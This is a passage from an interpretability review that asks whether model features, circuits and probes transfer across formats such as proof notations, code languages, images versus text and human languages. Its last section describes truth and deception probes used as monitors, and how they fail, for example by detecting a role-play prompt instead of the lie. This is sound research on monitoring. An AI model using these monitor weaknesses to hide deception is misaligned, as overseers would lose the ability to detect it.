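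The questions are also nearly identical. All the circuits come from the same generator, their inputs and gates are labelled the same way, and each is followed by the same kind of question. Changing a few gates or connections barely affects an average over several hundred tokens, so the variation within each format is bound to be small. If more varied questions had made the remaining 3.2% ten times larger in absolute terms, $R$ would have been only 75%. The comparable figure for Mathewson's 101 very different concepts was 25.7%.

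The value of $R$ therefore depends on how varied the content is. It also doesn't show whether the small differences between circuits are the same in every format. To find out, researchers could subtract each format's average and check whether a circuit in Lisp is closest to the same circuit in Boolean notation. The appendix doesn't include this comparison.

In the geometric model from the first section, a high $R$ means that the format part $m_f$ varies a lot compared with everything else. Swapping whole activations between formats could therefore fail, and possibly so could using a shared threshold, but the concept could still have the same direction in all 15 formats.

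The clusters don't explain the differences in accuracy either. Even the formats on which Qwen3-32B scored over 90% fall in separate clusters, so a model can solve the same problem in several formats without its averaged activations clustering together. Two attention measures that Yang and colleagues propose as signs of good internal organisation also fail to explain the differences. One is how much attention goes to the important parts of the circuit, and the other is how stable the attention pattern is from one layer to the next. A truth-table encoding scored higher than Lisp on both, although the model's accuracy was 21% on the truth tables and 94% on Lisp.

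### Matching theorems through rare features

The remedy suggested above, removing what all texts in a format have in common, has an equivalent for SAE features. A separate team, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), tested it in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*. They used mathematical problems written for four proof assistants, programs that check proofs, each with its own notation: Lean 4, Isabelle, HOL Light and Metamath. The task was to take a problem in Lean and find the same problem among all those written in another notation, after names and comments had been removed from the problems.

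The researchers multiplied each feature's strength by a weight that depends on how rare the feature is:

$$\text{weight}_i = \max\left(0,\ \log \frac{N}{1+n_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of problems in the target notation and $n_i$ is the number of those problems on which feature $i$ fires. A feature that fires on only a few problems gets a large weight, while one that fires on every Metamath problem, and so probably marks the notation, gets a weight of zero.

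The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. The score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct problem, so it is 1 if the correct problem always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Lean matched with | Characters and words only | Whole activations | SAE features | SAE features weighted by rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.882 | 0.961 |
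| HOL Light | 0.741 | 0.539 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.661 |

Whole activations worked well for Isabelle, whose notation resembles Lean's, but badly for Metamath, whose notation doesn't. Unweighted SAE features did even worse. Weighting them raised the Metamath score from 0.095 to 0.661, so the model did have features that fired on the same problem in both notations, but more common features had obscured them. Weighting alone can't explain the increase, because a random dictionary with the same weights scored only 0.146.

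These results are good evidence for shared features, the second sense, but weaker evidence for shared meaning, because matching characters and words scored 0.615 for Metamath without a model. Some of the rare features may just respond to an unusual number that appears in both versions. The improvement over text matching was larger for HOL Light, and also for Metamath in Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.787. The problems have been public for years, so the models may have seen several versions during training.

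The method made almost no difference to the scores for programs in seven programming languages. The score rose from 0.454 to 0.464 in Gemma and fell from 0.451 to 0.442 in Llama. Matching words scored slightly higher, at 0.468, because programmers tend to keep the same variable names when they rewrite a program in another language. These shared names make it hard to tell whether a model recognises an algorithm or only its vocabulary.

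### The same algorithm in different programming languages

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, compared solutions to the same problems in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. They averaged the activations over each program and found that the averages for solutions to the same problem were most similar in the middle layers (8–15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 31–43 of 64 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B). Renaming all the variables without changing the language also had little effect in these layers.

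Probes for grammatical structure, such as whether a token belongs to a loop or a function definition, were least accurate within the same ranges. Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that the middle layers represent the algorithm and discard much of the surface syntax. The theory of Doshi and colleagues predicts this pattern.

The similarity scores lack a baseline, though, because Yin and colleagues compared only programs that solve the same problem. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports that in three code models, even randomly paired programs had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the model and layer. All the activations point in roughly the same direction, so a high similarity between two programs may have nothing to do with what they compute.

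Program length is another source of error. In the collection that Diera and colleagues used, accepted solutions averaged about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust. At some layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, how close a programming language seemed to English depended almost entirely on program length, with an absolute correlation of up to 0.96.

Researchers had been looking for a programming language that might play the central role English seems to play among human languages, but earlier studies disagreed on which one. *Beyond Language Boundaries* (2025) put Go at the centre of 19 languages, while another analysis that Diera and colleagues discuss found C# closest to the others and Python furthest away.

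After correcting for the common direction and length, Diera and colleagues found no universal centre. Python and Ruby were close together in all three models, but most other relationships varied between models. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English, and Java, C, C++ and Go were furthest. Shared words don't explain this order, since Java has the most words in common with the English problem descriptions.

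These comparisons mainly describe the part of the activation that reflects format. Diera and colleagues compared the average activation for each programming language, or paired programs with English descriptions of randomly chosen problems. A programming language could be close to English on these measures even if the model failed to connect any program with its own description.

A further experiment did test content. For 100 problems, Diera and colleagues took a solution in one programming language and tried to find the solution to the same problem in another. Before searching, they rotated the activations for both languages to fit those of a third, which served as a bridge. The average score, calculated as for the proof assistants, was 0.19–0.22, depending on the bridge. Guessing among 100 programs would score about 0.05. When they searched for programs using English descriptions, the scores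 were only 0.08–0.14.

The models therefore represent something about the problem similarly across programming languages, and less similarly between English and code. This is weak evidence for a shared direction, because a concept could have quite different directions in two languages before the rotation, learned from other problems, aligned them. The rotations were also learned from few examples, which may have lowered the scores.

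### Shared neurons

Yin and colleagues also looked for language-specific neurons, which is relevant to the fifth sense, shared components. They selected neurons whose activity strongly affected the model's predictions in one language but not in the others, set that activity to zero and asked the model to write programs.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 315 neurons specific to Go cut the share of Go problems solved in three attempts from 35% to 4%, but hardly affected Python. Removing the Python neurons cut the Python score from 46% to 8% and the JavaScript score from 41% to 9%. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removing Python neurons lowered the Python score from 77% to 44% but left JavaScript almost unchanged. Two languages can therefore depend on the same neurons in one model but not in another.

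Removing a set of neurons that were active in all five languages reduced every score to zero. Removing the same number of random neurons from Llama-3.1-8B left it solving 8–21% of the problems. The shared neurons may be necessary for producing any coherent text, so the result doesn't show that they represent algorithms.

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) offers a more specific comparison, studying Python and Rust constructs, such as the `for` loop, in two code models of about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. For each construct, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that contained it and found the neurons active on all of them, then discarded those that were also active when the keyword appeared in a comment, a string or a variable name. For a `for` loop, the remaining neurons should respond to the loop itself rather than to the word "for".

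Wilam paired seven Python constructs with their Rust counterparts and counted a pair as shared if at least 10% of the neurons in the smaller set also appeared in the larger one. All seven pairs passed in DeepSeek-Coder, with an average overlap of 39%. Six passed in Qwen2.5-Coder, with an average overlap of 20%. The exception was function definition, which Python writes as `def` and Rust as `fn`.

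The 10% threshold may be too lenient. At one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, random groups of Rust constructs had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.112. Two sets of equal size with that overlap share about 20% of their members. This baseline is imperfect because the constructs all belong to one language. Comparing Python's `for` with an unrelated Rust construct, such as `return`, would be a better check.

In Wilam's results, the clearest neurons for constructs were in layers 17–19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Coder and layers 6–7 of 32 in DeepSeek-Coder. Within each model, the layers were similar for Python and Rust. The difference in depth between the two models also complicates the idea that shared concepts belong in the middle layers, and it means that the best depth for a probe in one model would not be the best in the other.

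### Is Rust an outlier?

Rust may be the least typical of these programming languages. In Diera and colleagues' experiments, it ranked last of 11 languages as a bridge, both between programming languages and from English to code. In the two models Wilam studied, the proportion of active neurons specific to a construct was two to three times higher for Rust than for Python.

Neither result shows that the models represent Rust separately from other languages. Wilam attributes the difference in neurons to Rust's stricter syntax, which makes its keywords less ambiguous. Most of the paired constructs still shared neurons with Python. In the bridge experiment, Diera and colleagues did not match program lengths, and the Rust solutions were the longest. *Beyond Language Boundaries* grouped Rust with JavaScript, Go, Kotlin and others. Rust may be a difficult case for a probe trained on Python, but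 these studies don't test that directly.

### JSON, XML, HTML and LaTeX

Apart from the work on SVG drawings described earlier, there seems to be very little research on whether internal features stay the same across markup and data formats. The survey *LLM/Agent-as-Data-Analyst* (2025) describes even the broader work on combining language models with markup as limited. Most of the available evidence is about models' behaviour.

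*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested models as agents before any training to follow instructions. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B completed 4% of tasks on the first attempt when the whole interaction was in JSON, 27% in XML and 33% in a mixture of Markdown and XML. The order was the same for a second model.

A format can also affect a model's answers when the model has no difficulty producing it. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) counted only models that followed the requested format at least 90% of the time. Asking for JSON or XML made their answers more predictable by about 0.2 bits on average, while YAML and CSV had no reliable effect. The study suggests that training partly explains this, because models learn to write JSON and XML when they call tools but mostly read YAML and CSV.

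Neither experiment shows where the difference arises. A model might represent a task the same way in JSON and XML but have trouble writing valid JSON, or it might represent the task differently from the start. This would be relatively easy to test with data formats, because software can convert a JSON file to YAML without changing any keys or values, much as it can convert Serbian from one script to the other. Researchers could then measure how often a feature that fires on the JSON version does not fire on the YAML version.

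## Images and diagrams compared with text

A model receives JSON and YAML as tokens from the same vocabulary. Images aren't made of these tokens, so a vision-language model needs a second network to convert them into a form its layers can process.

In most of the models in this section, an adapter connects the image encoder to the language model. The adapter, which can be as simple as one matrix multiplication, converts each of the encoder's lists of numbers to the length the language model expects. These converted lists are called image tokens. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, the encoder resizes each picture to 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into 4,096 patches, which the model then pools into 256 image tokens (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*).

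A picture and its description start far apart in the model's vector space for three reasons. A text token must start as one of the fixed vectors in the model's vocabulary, while an image token can start anywhere in the space. Images and text also divide content differently. A banana may cover thirty patches, and one patch may show part of a banana and part of a table. Finally, training rewards the adapter when the model gives the right caption or answer, so an image token doesn't need to resemble a word as long as later layers respond to it correctly.

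### Where image tokens start to match language features

*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) examines where in a model image and text representations converge. The researchers connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2b with a linear map. They froze both models and trained only the map, using 595,000 captioned pictures and 665,000 examples of instructions with answers. Because the language model was unchanged, they could still use the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Google had already trained on its text activations.

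If image tokens use the same directions as text, these SAEs should reconstruct them accurately from a few features, and the labels of those features should fit the picture. Venhoff and colleagues measured the reconstruction error and the share of active features at every layer. To check the labels, they discarded features that fired on more than 5% of pictures or more than 0.5% of the original text data. They then took the three strongest remaining features for each of 1,000 pictures and asked GPT-4o whether any of the labels strongly matched something in the picture.

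In the early layers, the SAEs reconstructed image tokens less accurately and used more features, and the labels matched less often. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26.

This is good evidence of shared directions in the later layers, because the language model had never trained on pictures and so could not have learned separate features for them. The adapter apparently produced inputs that look unlike words at first but later lead to the right language features. A single linear map was enough to do this, which fits the coarse agreement between separately trained image and text models described earlier.

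The label test is lenient, though, because one match among three labels is enough. It also ignores anything in the picture for which no feature fired, so it can't give a miss rate like the one Karne calculated for Serbian. The frozen design also forces the adapter to use existing language features, whereas a model that trains on pictures can develop others. The frozen model answered 40% of questions correctly on GQA, a test about photographs, compared with 62% for LLaVA-1.5, whose language model was not frozen.

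### One concept, two directions

CLIP and similar models seem the most likely to use the same direction for a concept in images and text, because training pulls the embeddings of matching pictures and captions together. But a fixed offset remains between image and text embeddings, as the first section described. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) asked whether the directions of individual concepts also differ.

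The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of photographs and another on the embeddings of their captions. They matched image features to text features by how strongly their activity correlated across photograph-caption pairs. They then compared the directions of the matched features by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity and is 0 for identical directions.

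A pair of features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, which is an angle of about 55°. A pair for police officers had a distance of 0.50, which is an angle of 60°. Pairs with higher correlations tended to be closer, but even those with a correlation of at least 0.8 did not cluster near a distance of zero. The pattern was the same in four families of models, including CLIP and SigLIP 2.

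At 60°, a probe built on captions would pick up only half of the concept in pictures, as in the first section's table. But these angles are estimates, and the SAEs may account for part of them. Separately trained SAEs can divide up concepts differently, so that one has a feature for baseball as a whole and another has one for batters. Comparing two SAEs trained on different sets of captions would show how large an angle arises without a change of format.

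Lee and colleagues also prove that if a picture and its caption have different embeddings on average, at least one concept must have different directions in the two. But they assume that an embedding is a sum of concepts, with no fixed offset for its format. With such an offset, the embeddings can differ even if every concept has the same direction in both. The measured angles are therefore better evidence than the proof.

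Lee and colleagues suggest that how often a concept appears may explain the differences. Training rewards similarity between whole embeddings, and common concepts contribute more to that similarity, so the image and text representations of rarer concepts may stay further apart. This would resemble the pattern Karne found across languages and scripts.

Different directions also cause trouble for a single SAE trained on both formats. To reconstruct both accurately, it needs two dictionary entries for baseball, one for pictures and one for captions. Other researchers had tried to prevent this by penalising the SAE when matching inputs activated different entries. With a strong enough penalty, the two entries merge into one that points halfway between the original directions. If the cosine between those directions is $\rho$, the merged entry loses a fraction

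$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

of each one's squared length. For the police officer features, where $\rho$ is 0.5, that is a quarter.

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose keeping the two SAEs separate and pairing their entries afterwards, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. When SAE features were used to find the right caption for a picture, this method ranked it first 16.0% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the best alternative. When the task was to name the object in a picture, one of the penalty methods did slightly better (26.6% against 25.1%).

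Pairing an image feature with a text feature lets an auditor treat them as one concept, but their directions remain different. It also requires matched pictures and captions. Lee and colleagues tested only models that produce embeddings, so the directions might still converge in the later layers of models that answer questions, such as LLaVA.

### Circuits for the same task

Nikankin and colleagues studied such models as they carried out a task. The details of the models' circuits, which the first section introduced, show where the two formats diverge.

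The researchers used five tasks: counting objects, doing sums, naming the colour of an object in a row, recalling facts about people or landmarks, and judging the mood of a scene. Each prompt has three parts: the data, a question about it, and the last token, where the answer comes. For counting, the data is either a picture of objects or a list such as "book tree book cup", and the question is how many trees there are.

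To find a circuit, the researchers estimated how much each component's activation mattered for choosing the right answer over the answer to another prompt. They kept the highest-ranked components and replaced the activations of the rest with those from the other prompt. The circuit was the smallest set that preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the right answer. On average, it contained 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for pictures.

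| Part of the prompt | Overlap between picture and text circuits | Effect of swapping that part's components |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Almost none | Performance fell to the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | Little loss |
| Answer | 38% | Little loss |

These overlaps are corrected for chance, so random sets of components would give 0%. The 12% overlap is surprising because the question is almost the same either way. Since the swap worked, the model must have several components that can do similar work, and which of them matter most depends on the format of the data.

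The swap exchanged lists of components, not activations. When the input is a list of words, a component taken from the picture circuit still receives activations computed from those words. The result is therefore evidence about shared circuits (the fifth sense of "the same"), not about interchange.

### Moving late activations to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues then asked why the models usually did worse on pictures. For each image token, they found the most similar token in the text version of the same problem. This similarity increased with depth, but it became high only after the question tokens had already collected information from the picture. To test whether this delay lowered accuracy, they used a method called back-patching:

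1. Run the model on a picture and a question, and save the activations of the image tokens at a late layer.
2. Start the run again and, at an earlier layer, replace the image tokens' activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the run continue from there to the answer.

The question tokens can now use image tokens that are already more like text. Accuracy on pictures rose by an average of 4.6 points, closing about 32% of the gap with text. The gain ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on facts to 17.8 points for Pixtral-12B on moods.

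Back-patching involves no training and adds only what the model itself computed from the same picture. If it helps, the model must have computed useful information too late for the question tokens to use it. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that image tokens match language features only in the later layers.

Another possible explanation is that image tokens benefit just from passing through some layers twice. As a control, the researchers back-patched text prompts in the same way, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. But this control is weak for some tasks, because the models had almost no room to improve on the text version. Qwen2-VL and Gemma-3-12B already solved 99% of the sums given as text, compared with 68% and 88% of the sums given as pictures.

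The reported gains also come from the best of many layer combinations, which makes them somewhat larger than they would be with layers fixed in advance. Even with the best combination, about two-thirds of the gap remained, and back-patching more than once usually made accuracy worse. Late alignment is therefore probably one cause of the gap but not the main one.

### A visual pathway in Gemma 3

The circuit-tracing study of Gemma-3-4B shows in more detail what happens before the model's representations of different formats converge. Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for each layer, similar to the one Lindsey and colleagues used for Claude, traced how features affected one another, and then grouped the features by hand.

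In Gemma 3, features that responded to both a picture's appearance and its meaning emerged only around layer 20 of 34. Venhoff and colleagues found a similar relative depth, although their language model was frozen and, unlike Gemma 3, had not trained on pictures.

Before that depth, the visual features also represented things that were not in the picture. A picture of Mars activated visual features associated with space shuttles, even without supporting text. A picture of "1+2" activated features in the middle layers for the appearance of the numeral 3, so the model seems to do some of the addition with visual features. Even in high layers, some features responded to sea otters, seals and beavers alike, which look similar but belong to different groups of animals.

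In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". When they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those from a picture of Earth, the output changed to Earth. This shows that the visual features affect the answer, but both sets came from pictures. Inserting features from the written word "Earth" would have tested whether features from text and pictures are interchangeable.

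The study covers one model and a few chosen cases, and does not measure how often the pattern holds. Still, the visual features for sums may explain why Nikankin and colleagues could not swap the components that process the data. The model may do part of the task while processing the picture, using features that the text version doesn't need.

### Diagrams and their notation

None of these four studies compares a diagram with its text notation. They mostly use photographs, generated pictures, computer-drawn scenes and printed sums. The results could differ for diagrams, because a diagram's meaning depends on conventions and exact connections. A photograph still shows a banana if the banana is moved, but moving one end of a line in a network diagram can change the answer to a question about the network.

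For diagrams, almost all the evidence comes from models' answers. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, wrote 3,200 multiple-choice problems in four fields that have standard notations for both text and pictures. Software converted most of the text versions into diagrams, so the pairs match closely. A chess position, for example, appears either as a picture of the board or as a line of letters and numbers. (The text also records a few things the board can't show, such as whether a player may still castle.)

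The table gives results for two of the 21 models. Guessing would score 25%.

| Field | Text version | Picture version | GPT-5, text / picture | Claude Opus 4.1, text / picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Position code | Board | 71.0% / 74.6% | 80.6% / 71.8% |
| Chemistry | Molecule code | Structural diagram | 91.0% / 75.8% | 94.5% / 85.1% |
| Music | Letter notation | Sheet music | 80.6% / 34.3% | 58.1% / 34.8% |
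| Networks | Table of connections | Drawing of points and lines | 79.1% / 68.4% | 97.4% / 39.4% |

Overall, GPT-5 solved 80.4% of the text versions and 63.2% of the picture versions. Tang and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the same answer to both versions of a problem, right or wrong, which was 62.7% for GPT-5. If its answers to the two versions were unrelated, and its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the expected agreement would be

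$$p_t\,p_d + \frac{(1-p_t)(1-p_d)}{3},$$

where $p_t$ and $p_d$ are its accuracies on text and diagrams. This comes to 53%. The most it could have reached with those accuracies is 83%, so GPT-5 was about a third of the way from chance to the maximum. Even that may overstate how much the two formats have in common, because problems that are hard in any format also produce agreement.

Low agreement may mean that the model misread one of the versions, so it doesn't show that the model represents the concepts differently. For example, a model that misses a connection in a drawing gets the problem wrong even if it represents connections identically in both formats. Tang and colleagues found that models reading network drawings invented details near places where the boundaries between image patches cut through crossing lines. In chemistry, tokenizers split the molecule codes into meaningless pieces.

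IsoBench (2024) follows the same principle as SEAM. In one of its tasks, a model must decide whether a function is even, odd or neither, given either its formula or its graph. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) used this task with the formula rather than IsoBench's Python version, because with code as the text format, a gap between text and pictures might really be a gap between code and prose.

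Giving a model a problem as both text and image helps in some tests but not in others. In *Compose and Fuse* (2025), adding the picture to the text on IsoBench brought little or no improvement, and in *ASCIIEval* no model benefited from receiving ASCII art in both forms. On SEAM's network problems, however, GPT-5 scored 99.9% with both versions, well above its score with either one alone, so it must have got something from each version that it couldn't reliably get from the other.

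Researchers could also use SEAM's pairs for the missing internal tests. With an open model, they could take a feature that fires on a molecule's code, check whether it also fires on the structural diagram, and calculate a miss rate, as Karne did for the two Serbian scripts.

### What a gap in answers reveals

The simplest way to turn text into a picture is to photograph it or render it as an image. The words stay the same, but many models do much worse on the image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on text and on images of the same text. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% on text and 30.7% on images, while GPT-5.2 scored 95.8% and 96.5%.

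Sun and colleagues examined more than 4,000 errors and concluded that the main cause was a lack of written reasoning. When given images instead of text, models wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter and skipped the intermediate steps. Transcribing the text first helped some models. InternVL3-8B scored 42.5% on images of the problems, but 87.9% when it transcribed the text in one run and solved the problem from that transcription in another. Training models on images paired with their own reasoning from the text versions closed the gap between image and text performance.

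A model's accuracy could therefore differ greatly between images and text even if its features for the two are very similar. For example, it could represent every number in an image as it does in text and still get the sum wrong because it answered too quickly. The gap also depends on how the image looks, since changing the font alone moved accuracy by up to 47 points.

With natural pictures, a model must also recognise what they show. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced words such as "cards" and "gas tank" in 1,516 exam questions with pictures of those things. They tested 42 models, including versions of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6. Every model did worse with pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 points (19.6 on average). Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5.

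In one control, adding blank pictures to the original questions hardly changed accuracy, so the longer input doesn't explain the loss. In another, replacing words with images of the same words in print reduced accuracy much less than replacing them with natural pictures. Most of the difficulty must therefore be in identifying the intended concept from a natural picture.

The intended concept isn't always clear to people either. Two people who tried to identify it were right for 92% and 89% of the pictures. If each picture has an independent 10% chance of being misread, a question with the average 4.6 pictures has about a 38% chance of containing at least one misread picture. The context of the question should help, but unclear pictures could account for the whole of a gap of a few points, such as the 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash.

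A model's gap on one test may also be a poor predictor of its gap on another. For the eight models that appear in both TokenSwap and SEAM, accuracies correlated strongly between the tests, but the gaps between text and pictures did not ($r = -0.03$). Eight models are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a reason for caution about using tests on everyday pictures to predict how a model will handle diagrams.

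Hua and colleagues also trained the model Qwen2-VL-7B on instructions in which pictures replaced some of the words. Its gap was 16.7 points, compared with 26.8 after training on the same instructions in text only. Similarly, mixing phrases helped a probe transfer between Doshi and colleagues' artificial languages. Hua and colleagues measured only the model's answers, so we don't know whether the training also brought the directions for pictures and words closer together.

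Equal scores on pictures and text would not settle that question either, because a model that reasons in writing can describe a picture in words and work from that description. It could then score equally well on both even if its image tokens shared no directions with words. In that case, a probe trained on text might detect a concept in the description but miss it in the image tokens. If the model answered without describing the picture, the probe would have nothing to detect.

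## Probes trained in one format and tested in another

To test directly whether a lie detector built on English prose works elsewhere, researchers train a probe for truth or deception on one kind of input, freeze it, and test it on another. A high AUROC is evidence that the two kinds of input share a direction, but not that they share a threshold. If the AUROC is low, researchers need to train a new probe on the new inputs to tell whether the direction has changed (rotation) or the signal has weakened (attenuation).

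The new inputs can differ from the old ones in three ways, which papers often mix:

- Format: the claim "Paris is in France" appears in Chinese or in slang.
- Instruction: the same sentence appears inside a new prompt, such as "Is the following correct?"
- Task: the probe has to recognise a different kind of truth or lie, such as a wrong sum or flattery.

All three may occur at once when a monitor, such as a probe for harmful requests, is deployed, but only the first tests format invariance.

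### The same claim in new words

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) ran one of the best-controlled tests of how wording affects probes, in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and an informal post. They then trained probes in four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on the textbook versions of 400 questions, and tested them on the other 100 questions in all four styles.

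AUROC averaged 0.775 on textbook prose and fell by 0.095 in the other styles, most of all in clinical notes. Mishra and colleagues call the truth direction largely robust to style. That is a little generous, because guessing scores 0.5 and the probes therefore lost about a third of their advantage over it. They also chose the best layer for each style using the test questions, and other ways of choosing it gave losses of 0.080 to 0.160. Training on a mixture of the four styles recovered 0.061 on average, so part of the loss came from narrow training data.

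The threshold transferred less well across styles than the direction did. In one model, the best threshold on the probe's 0-to-1 score varied from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. Some of this variation may be noise, since each style had only 200 test texts.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* seems to contradict the result on style. In it, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos and stray punctuation to true and false statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and machine-translated them into French and Spanish. For simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUROC started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less predictable to the model.

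But Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version instead of reusing a frozen one, so their results show how well truth can be decoded from each version, and the drops look more like a weakened signal than a rotated one. Some alterations may also damage the content. For example, a typo in a city's name can leave any reader unsure which city it is. Unpredictable wording alone doesn't seem to hide the truth of a statement, because the clinical notes and informal posts in the medical study had 6–7 times the perplexity of the original exam questions.

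### Truth and lies in several languages

Rotation seems to explain much of one failure across languages. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 1,500 factual claims in eight languages and measured how strongly each model favoured the answer "true" over "false". A model computes this preference from its last activation using a fixed direction, which works like a frozen probe. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this read-out had an AUROC of 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, barely better than guessing. A fresh probe trained on the Arabic activations at an earlier layer scored 0.871, so the information was in the activations but the model did not use it in its answer.

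To test whether the Arabic activations were rotated, the researchers used 750 claims in both languages to fit a correction:

$$h \;\leftarrow\; (h - \mu_{\text{Arabic}})\,R + \mu_{\text{English}}$$

Here each $\mu$ is a language's average activation, and $R$ is a matrix that preserves lengths and angles, chosen to bring each Arabic claim as close as possible to its English counterpart. Such a correction can't add information about truth that the activation lacked. Applying it at three layers while the model ran raised the Arabic score to 0.841. Across all the models, similar corrections closed an average of 75% of the gap between English and the other languages.

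A control supports the explanation. Averaged over models and languages, the score was 0.820 without correction and 0.853 with it. The score fell to 0.621 when the researchers fitted the correction to mismatched claims, so the benefit depends on matching each claim with its own translation.

Rotation is only one of the disturbances. Replacing just the average activation, without any rotation, achieved 43% of the full gain. An offset can't change the ranking at the layer where it occurs, but it can affect what later layers compute. Fresh probes also scored slightly lower outside English (0.910 against 0.935), which suggests some attenuation. The problem was concentrated in small models. The average gap between English and the other languages was 0.116 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 0.014 in the 70-billion-parameter one.

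The most impressive transfer result concerns deception. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using English lies about capital cities. The same probe separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, with an AUROC of 1.0 in each language.

However, the probe may have detected the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. The model gave honest answers to a plain question, but lied in response to a longer prompt that set up a fiction game in which the false answer was correct. Nyoma ruled out length as the cause by padding the honest prompts with meaningless filler until they matched the length of the lying prompts, and the score stayed at 1.0. But the filler introduced a new difference, since only the honest prompts contained it.

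To compare models with different activation spaces, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations of 48 fixed prompts. A probe trained this way on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.96 on lies in Phi-3, a Microsoft model, but close to 0 after padding, which means it ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Translating the facts left the score perfect. Replacing the fiction game with a bluffing game, which changed the reason for lying, lowered AUROC to an average of 0.873 within the same model family and 0.821 across families.

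Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained probes in 17 languages to detect whether a verb agrees with its subject, then tested each one in the other 16. Accuracy fell as the languages became less alike in syntax ($r = -0.66$). This result lies between the successes and failures above, but it is hard to interpret because the probes were weak.

In Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, however, the probe did no better than guessing even in the language it was trained on. These are four of the five languages that differ most from the rest, so some of the apparent loss with distance must come from probes that had not worked in the first place. Without these four languages, the correlation was −0.47 (95% confidence interval −0.77 to +0.18). Excluding them also removed many of the largest distances, which tends to weaken a correlation, so the data can't show how much of the original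 pattern was real.

Steering gave clearer evidence of a shared direction. Rahbar added one language's direction while the model processed text in another, then measured the model's preference for grammatical sentences. The effect was larger than that of random directions in 223 of 272 language pairs. Each of the 17 languages' directions strengthened this preference on average, including the four whose probes had failed.

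### The same claim under a new instruction

Adding a few words around a statement can change a truth direction more than rewriting the statement does. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, presented statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" either alone or between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". In Llama 3.1 8B, the truth directions for simple geographical facts with and without the question were nearly orthogonal. When the researchers trained a probe on the bare statements and tested it unchanged on the questions, its AUROC dropped sharply at certain layers. The drop was smaller for arithmetic probes.

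Yet the directions for differently worded questions were closely aligned. The directions seem to depend on whether the prompt asks for a judgement, not on how it is worded. This is probably because a model can continue a bare statement without working out whether it is true, but must work that out to answer the question. Asking for a judgement also helped probes transfer between tasks. A probe trained on sums with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred weakly to geographical facts when the statements stood alone, but scored 0.96 when the prompts asked for a judgement.

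The chat format can have a similar effect. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, trained one truth probe on bare statements and another on the same statements written as an assistant's replies, reading the token that ends the reply. The first probe scored 0.628 on answers generated by Llama 3.3 70B, and the second scored 0.899.

Those answers came from a role-play experiment in which the model answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an assistant. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested scored between 0.86 and 0.94.

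In this first test, however, every false answer followed a prompt to play a character, and every true answer followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the role-play. When the researchers put true and false answers under the same character's prompt, the score of a probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The score of another probe, which reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Nyoma's test of lies in five languages has the same weakness, because a probe could again identify the lies from the prompt.

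### Why a failed transfer can hide a shared direction

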